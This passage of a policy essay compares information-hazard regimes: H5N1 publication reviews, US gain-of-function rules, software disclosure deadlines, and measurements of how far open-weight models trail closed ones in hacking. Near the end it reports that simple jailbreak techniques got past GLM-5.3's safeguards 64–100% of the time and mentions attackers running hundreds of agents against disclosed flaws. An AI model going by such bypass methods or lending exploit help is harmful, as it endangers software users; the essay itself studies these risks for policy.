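Several researchers now want to extend the idea from single papers to the data used to train AI models for biology. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose limiting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Their co-authors include Imperiale, who sat on the board in 2012, and Jassi Pannu. Pannu told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have the data, but that nobody should post them where downloads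 can't be tracked. Pannu added that no expert guidance yet identifies the risky data, so some AI developers guess and leave viral data out of training. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests similar tiers of access for the tools themselves.

Such limits could slow the response to an emergency. A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises both proposals but asks what would have happened in early 2020 if scientists had needed approval to see data on the new virus.

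### Whether publication was worth the risk

The experiments showed that H5N1 could become able to spread easily between mammals, which scientists had not known before. This gave governments a reason to keep or enlarge their vaccine stockpiles, but they could have learned it from a redacted paper. The argument for printing the details was that laboratories could compare them with viruses found in birds, pigs and people, and so get early warning of a dangerous strain and choose better strains for vaccines.

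The minority on the board doubted this second benefit. A virus in the wild might mutate differently than it had in the laboratory, so people looking for the published mutations might miss the ones that mattered. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Kawaoka partly agreed with such critics, and recommended that laboratories look for dangerous traits instead of relying on a list of mutations.

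The case against publication rested on a small chance of catastrophe. The 1918 flu was devastating, with a lower fatality rate than H5N1 has had in its confirmed patients. Defenders of publication replied that the altered viruses might behave differently in people, and that repeating the work took skill that no paper could supply. Much of the fear also concerned laboratory accidents, which could happen whether or not anyone published, although a published method could encourage more laboratories to try it.

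Gottron and Shea observe that there is no accepted method for calculating the probabilities. Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people. If publication raises the chance of one by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 lives; if it raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000. Most people would call both chances tiny, and nobody in 2012 could have shown which was closer to the truth.

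Laboratories check new H5N1 samples for changes associated with adaptation to mammals, which is roughly what defenders of publication had in mind. But that practice draws on many studies, and it is still hard to say how much either paper added to it.

No misuse of the papers has come to public attention either, but that is reassuring only about large risks. If the chance of misuse were 1 in 100 each year, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would be about 87%. At 1 in 1,000, it would be nearly 99%. Because no misuse is the likely result in both cases, the record so far cannot distinguish between them. It is also a poor guide to the future, because the experiments may become easier to repeat as skills and tools spread. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel note that by August 2025 four leading AI companies had disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge.

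### Who reviewed the 1918 flu and horsepox papers

In 2005 scientists published papers on reconstructing the extinct virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The newly formed NSABB recommended full publication. Paul Keim, who later chaired the board, told *Scientific American* that he wished it had taken more time, and that he had some regrets because of the effect the case would have had on policy.

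In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. A private company had helped pay for the work, so the US rules on federally funded research did not apply. The journal's committee on dual-use research had cleared the paper.

| Work | Who reviewed publication | When | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 flu (2005) | NSABB | After the work, at short notice | Do the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse? |
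| H5N1 (2011–12) | NSABB twice, a WHO group and the journals | After the authors had submitted the papers | NSABB first asked whether harm exceeded benefit, then whether anyone could directly misuse the details soon |
| Horsepox (2018) | The journal's committee | After the authors had submitted the paper | Do the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse? |

In all three cases the reviewers started after the scientists had finished, and the work was published. That does not prove the reviewers wrong. But by the time they started, the scientists already knew how to do the work, so withholding the paper could prevent only part of the harm, and it would still have been a considerable loss to the scientists and other researchers.

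### The US rules since 2012

The government tried to move the review earlier. On March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting, the government published a policy that told funding agencies to check their projects for dual-use research of concern. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions a role in oversight.

In October 2014 the White House went further and paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. The pause lasted until 2017. An NIH committee advised on which proposals it covered, and this became contentious after COVID-19. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, recounts that officials told Congress that coronavirus experiments at a Wuhan laboratory had fallen outside the definition,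 and that critics called this false. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory or with animals.

A 2017 framework replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals by a panel above the funding agency, but the agency still decided which proposals to refer to the panel. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. An agency such as NIH wants the research it funds to succeed, so it is poorly placed to decide whether that research needs outside review.

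A broader 2024 policy merged the two sets of rules and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH cut off some projects abroad and suspended others in the United States. The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

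The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It lists seven outcomes, among them making a biological agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it infects and re-creating an extinct one. Research falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The government would therefore probably now refuse to fund the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and perhaps the H5N1 experiments it once requested.

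For work that might fall under the ban, the policy sets up a review before any money moves:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal could produce one of the seven outcomes.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits and plan changes that would keep the work outside the ban.
3. A single independent body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
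4. If the work later takes a dangerous turn, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is safe. This corrects a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which nobody outside the agency had to see proposals the agency did not refer. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

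The definition is the policy's weak point. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government pay for safer facilities and training than ban research that may help against disease.

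The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the independent body and 120 days to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until both exist. Institutions that receive federal money must report similar work funded by other sources, but the ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it would require further legal action. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country or institution that the government distrusts. It calls for officials to monitor AI in biology but only suggests that journals consider extra review for risky manuscripts.

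### What earlier review makes possible

Before an experiment begins, a funder can decline to fund it, ask for a safer design, require a more secure laboratory or decide who will see the results. After it ends, the altered virus is in a freezer and several people know how to make it. The funder and the journal can then argue only about publishing the paper.

Even the NSABB members who voted against Fouchier's H5N1 paper supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, because Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains. That design choice, made before the experiment, did more to make the paper publishable than any cut the board could have recommended afterwards. The NSABB said that institutions should manage such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready.

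Early review is limited because reviewers have to predict what the work will find. The NSA, for example, did not foresee RSA from Rivest's grant proposal. Reviewers may also stop useful work out of caution, as the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest. So research that passes early review also needs a later check for unexpected results.

A developer that may release model weights can make some of the same choices before training. It can decide what to leave out of the training data, which test results would rule out an open release and who else should judge them. If it waits until the model is finished, it will already have spent the money and may have promised customers the weights. The developer can, however, test the model itself before anyone else has a copy, whereas the NSABB had to guess from ferrets what the viruses would do in people.

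## Software vulnerabilities: disclosure on a deadline

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as reading other people's files. Someone who finds a vulnerability faces much the same problem as the flu researchers in 2012, because publishing the details warns users but also shows attackers how to exploit it. But software usually has a vendor who can correct it, so security researchers have developed a procedure in which they tell the vendor privately, wait for a set time, and then publish even if the vendor has not produced a patch (a corrected version).

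### From secrecy to a clock

In the early 1990s, people who found software flaws mostly reported them to the vendor or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that has coordinated such reports since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC generally did not disclose a flaw publicly until a patch existed. A vendor could leave a flaw unfixed for years because its customers did not know about it.

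Frustrated researchers turned to "full disclosure". From 1993 they posted flaws to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, sometimes with working exploit code and without warning the vendor. That made vendors hurry, but attackers could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed published exploits for a series of worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers.

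By then CERT/CC (2000) had announced a compromise in a message to Bugtraq. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. It could move the date if, for example, attackers were already using the flaw or fixing it required changing a technical standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC still declined to publish exploit code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

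The best-known disclosure deadline is set by Project Zero, a Google team that since 2014 has looked for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. From 2021, if the vendor released a patch in time, the team waited until 30 days after the patch to publish, so that users could install it. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expired about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Companies that build the product into their own would then know to expect a fix.

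The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

### One flaw, from report to installation

An early dispute between Google and Microsoft shows the clock at work:

1. Report. On October 13, 2014, Project Zero told Microsoft privately about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user gain extra powers over the computer. The deadline was January 11, 2015.
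2. Embargo. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and planned to fix it in February. Project Zero replied that the deadline was the same for every vendor. Microsoft moved the fix to January 13, its regular monthly date for patches, and asked the team to wait the two extra days.
3. Publication. Project Zero refused, and published the flaw on January 11 with code that demonstrated it.
4. Patch. Microsoft released the fix on January 13.
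5. Installation. Computers that updated themselves soon had the fix. Companies that test patches before installing them took longer.

Usually the patch comes before publication. When Google published two days before Microsoft's patch, Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He had a point, because the early exposure did users no good. But the deadline had brought the fix forward by about a month, which it could do only because Microsoft believed Google would publish. A few weeks later Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch.

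### Does disclosure help?

In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and three colleagues used vulnerability records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching a flaw each day, half of such flaws would be fixed after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, that would take about 27 days.

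The records are old, and nobody disclosed the flaws at random, so the estimate may partly reflect which flaws became public. But the estimate fits what researchers on Bugtraq had seen.

Disclosure also leads to attacks. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly known. They used records of when 11 million computers downloaded harmless and malicious files. They looked for malicious files that exploited flaws that are now known, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw was disclosed.

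One study found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000 (abstract in Schneier 2012, *Studying Zero-Day Attacks*).

Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite this study. Secrecy left some people open to attack for most of a year, but disclosure brought in many more attackers. Zero-day attackers tend to choose a few valuable targets, whereas criminals who pick up a published flaw try it on everyone. The total harm therefore depends on how many people have installed the patch by the time those criminals start using the flaw.

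### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping quiet about a flaw is fairly safe if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the chance that somebody else would.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained data on about 200 exploits from a private group (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, RAND announcement, 2017). Outsiders rarely see such data. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. In a given year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws.

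Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the figure reached about 20% within 90 days.

The studies differ mainly in whom they could observe. RAND compared one group's secret collection of flaws with those that became public, so it missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Ablon called the overlap between groups "a big unknown" in a talk about the study. Herr and his co-authors counted reports to vendors, many from people searching the same popular products with similar tools, often for a reward. These people are bound to find the same flaws more often than a group looking for obscure flaws that will last.

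At a steady 5.7% a year, somebody else would find and disclose about one flaw in 70 before a 90-day embargo ended, compared with one in five at the Android rate. Neither study could show how many of the second finders were criminals.

### EternalBlue

The NSA also searches for flaws, and keeps some of them secret to use for spying. One was in the part of Windows that shares files across a network, and the NSA's exploit for it became known as EternalBlue. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence from it.

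Then someone obtained the NSA's tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted one of the tools, EternalBlue, online for anyone to download.

On May 12 a worm called WannaCry used it to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England's National Health Service. NotPetya followed on June 27. It started in Ukraine, through an update to a tax program, and crippled companies as far away as Denmark and the United States. The White House later put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

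At RAND's average rate, the chance that somebody else would find and disclose a flaw within five years is about 25%. The NSA might reasonably have accepted that risk when it kept EternalBlue secret, but somebody stole the exploit. Any argument for keeping something dangerous secret that relies on rediscovery rates also has to account for theft, and this applies to the weights of closed models too.

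The NSA's warning still mattered, because without it the leak would have come before the patch. But many computers were still unpatched when WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch's release and when NotPetya struck 105 days after it. Some ran old versions of Windows for which Microsoft no longer issued free patches, but most WannaCry victims could have installed the fix. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable to either attack.

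Organisations are still slow to patch flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for the rest, based on data from February 2026. At that pace, more than half of the exploited flaws would still be open 59 days after disclosure.

### How the US government decides what to keep

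The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw. The process existed before EternalBlue leaked, but the White House published its charter only in November 2017. An agency that finds an undisclosed flaw submits it with a proposal to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which runs the process's secretariat, notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to say whether they agree.

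If they can't agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it yields and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government normally tells the vendor within seven working days. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

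The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is an overriding reason to keep it secret. But outsiders cannot check how the board applies this rule, and flaws that the government obtained under a non-disclosure agreement may not go through the process at all. The secretariat also belongs to the agency with perhaps the most to gain from secrecy. The board reviews a decision to keep a flaw secret every year but can renew it indefinitely, so there is no deadline for disclosure.

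### How AI has changed the clock

AI models have become good at finding flaws, and the number of reports has risen sharply. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in the news site The Record. Epoch AI, a research group, counted only serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. Epoch AI adds that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

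Patches have not kept up with reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. By November 2, the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches, a patch rate of about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and patches take time to write. About 30,000 more candidate flaws had not been through outside review, which people still do by hand.

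Rediscovery also seems to be rising, because different models can find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a higher rate but gives no figure. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, the firm AISLE found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

A hint about a software flaw may now be enough for someone to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, working from a rough idea of what it was about. Project Zero's early notices therefore look riskier than they did in 2025, even though they name only the product.

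How much faster attackers have become depends on who is measuring:

- Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average time from patch to exploitation as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Attacks that begin before the patch count as negative, so a few very early ones can pull the average below zero.
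- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used VulnCheck's list of flaws known to have been exploited. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports the figure in that title in an article on the security firm Rapid7's data.

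The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Garrity is sceptical of the alarm because attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a number similar to those in 2024 and 2025, even though vendors and researchers were publishing far more flaws. Attackers were known to have used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, roughly the same share as for flaws in general.

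These figures end in June, and exploitation is often discovered late. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers think attackers are using AI mostly to work out flaws from patches and announcements, and less to discover new ones. In February a group began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were exploiting it within a week.

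Attackers have already used open-weight models to exploit newly disclosed flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by a venture-capital firm, describes an operator who set several hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model against a print-management program. The flaws had been public for four days. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

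In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines:

| Who | Old deadline | New deadline | What happens after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvanovich (Project Zero) | 90 days | Still 90; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | The separate 30-day wait is gone |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 1, 2027: 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | A 30-day wait for full details, down from 45 |

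Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that delaying publication after a patch no longer protects users, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Under the new rule, the details are published 90 days after the report, regardless of when the vendor releases a patch. Users therefore have 85 days to install a patch released on day 5 before the details appear, but only one day if it is released on day 89.

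Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared having to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and warned that some companies might give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting. The team therefore phased in the change. It will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips.

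The US government has also set deadlines for installing fixes. A June directive from CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, requires federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first. Flaws that meet all four of its risk criteria must be fixed within three days, CyberScoop reports.

Some deadlines have not become tighter in practice. Garrity found that Anthropic had left more than 150 of its findings unpublished past its own deadline. Anthropic has since acknowledged that serious flaws were overdue and given the affected projects another 30 days. The extension may be kind to overworked volunteers, but maintainers who see a deadline pass without consequences have less reason to believe the next one will be enforced.

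### Would a deadline work for model weights?

A disclosure deadline works when an identifiable party can fix the flaw, the fix reaches users, and the person threatening to publish is likely to do so. Model weights cannot be patched once released, so the only fix is to protect whatever the model could be used to attack.

Who could act on a warning before a model's release depends on the danger. If the model finds software flaws, the software's maintainers can fix them, but there are thousands of maintainers and many are volunteers. If it helps people disguise dangerous DNA orders, the makers of screening software can improve that software, as some did before *Science* published the 2025 paper on protein design. If it helps someone cause an epidemic in some other way, there may be nobody to notify who could do enough in 90 days, or even in a few years.

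Getting fixes to users before releasing a model is harder than doing so before disclosing a single flaw. A developer could run its model on important software before release, report the flaws it finds and wait for the patches, which would leave the released model fewer flaws to exploit. But the developer can't search everything, and somebody who retrains the model or spends more on running it may find flaws that the developer missed. Users also have to install the patches. Of the flaws Anthropic reported, 12% are known to be patched, so releasing a similar model's weights 90 days after telling maintainers would be far too early.

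The threat to publish is the part of deadline disclosure that applies least well to model weights. Microsoft could avoid embarrassment over its Windows flaw by fixing it. If a developer announced that it would release dangerous weights in 90 days, no single hospital or software project could prevent the harm by preparing faster, and most would probably never hear of the announcement. If they were not ready on day 90, the developer would have to withdraw the threat or release the weights anyway. Google could accept the risk of publishing in January 2015 because Microsoft's patch was two days away.

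Tying the release of dangerous weights to evidence that defenders are protected makes more sense than tying it to a date. But defenders would then have little reason to hurry, and a vendor that never fixed its software could block the release forever. Someone with authority over the defenders would have to press them to act, as CISA can with federal agencies. That could work for government computers, but no one has the same authority over a volunteer who maintains a program used worldwide.

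Defenders may also have less time to prepare than the developer planned, because another company can release a model with the same abilities first. In the same way, a second researcher can find a software flaw while it is still under embargo.

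## First step: estimating how soon others will have the same capability

Withholding a model's weights keeps its capabilities out of public hands only until someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model. Academics took years to rediscover GCHQ's secret cryptographic methods, but closed AI models now usually lead open-weight ones by months. Several groups have tried to measure this lead.

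### How to measure capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Evaluators measure it by giving many models the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well as a given open-weight model, and calculating the time between their release dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models with the Progress Index, a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

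For 64 days, people could get that level of ability only from closed models. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open-weight model had become, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. A developer deciding whether to withhold weights needs the 64-day figure. Even 64 days may be too short, because a closed developer may have had an equally good model in private for some time before releasing one.

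### The AI Security Institute's study of hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suited a technically minded novice, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

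AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
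| 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

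The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

AISI gave every model the same limit on how much text it could process, but attackers are more likely to be limited by money. For $85, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Where repeated attempts help, the lag for someone on a fixed budget may be shorter than AISI reported.

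AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, which makes it easier to attack than a well-guarded company. AISI also trusts the network results less than those from the 70 tasks, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out such a long plan. It warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking, so a developer worried about biological misuse would need a separate measurement.

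### Other measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of many tests using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ−θ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so a model that solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points.

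By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, the model AISI had matched it with on the 70 tasks. Its overall ability was closer to GPT-5.2's, which was released in December 2025. The open-weight model was therefore four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

To estimate the general lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes that day's best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

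The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as a match. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and accepts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If a match required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

Other estimates differ. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the lag has always been 6 to 18 months.

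In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's approach to estimate how far open-weight models lag in hacking. The best open-weight model by then, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

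Barry's estimate of the lag may look longer than AISI's from July because Barry counted back from October, although Z.AI had launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Subtracting release dates gives roughly four to five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, also found that the gap was still about the same. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

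### Why the answer depends on the test

Some tests have become too easy to reveal a lag. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and all the closed models scored at least 95%. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

The gap with the leading models tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was held back more by unreliability over long operations than by a lack of security knowledge. NIST reports that Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated network but fell well short of the leading American models. GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern. It narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews'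 *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

How soon others catch up depends on training data too. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking, and The Decoder, a news site, suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. This hypothesis relies on disputed allegations of distillation. A developer can also choose to lag in one domain. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

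Even for a single well-known model, estimates of how long others took to catch up can differ by months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, 71 days behind the closed frontier, which is exactly the time since GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm using other tests, thinks open-weight models didn't catch up with GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December, seven months after OpenAI's release.

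### Why the last lag is a poor forecast

AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A lag measured while closed models were improving steadily might have become much longer after such a jump.

Open-weight models also jumped in this case. Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in a test the company ran itself. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, so it had closed most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

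Extrapolating a trend is no more reliable. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index to predict when open-weight models would catch up. On the predicted day, the best open-weight model was three months behind by Raschka's measure.

There are few developers, so one company's decision can change the lag considerably. The four flagship models that Raschka lists besides Kimi K3.1 Pro were 71 to 175 days behind at release. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If this continued, the lag would shorten. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which would lengthen the lag.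 A developer should therefore plan for a range of dates.

### Three meanings of "available anyway"

Developers can defend a release by arguing that people could get the capability anyway. This might mean that an open-weight model already has it, that a closed model has it and people can get round the safeguards, or that somebody will probably release an open-weight model with it soon. These situations call for different decisions.

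If an equal open-weight model already exists, withholding a new one achieves very little, because a misuser can download the existing model. But the two must be equally good at the dangerous task once their safeguards are removed, and similar in price. GLM-5.2 cost nearly 40 times as much to run on AISI's network as V4-Pro did. If a developer released a model as skilled as GLM-5.2 and as cheap as V4-Pro, a criminal with little money would gain a capability they couldn't afford before.

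**A closed model with the same capability has safeguards, but people can get round them.** Someone who does may be able to cause the same harm today, but the provider can still step in, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It also matters how hard the safeguards are to beat. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that comparison. CAISI, which has no such interest, had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks.

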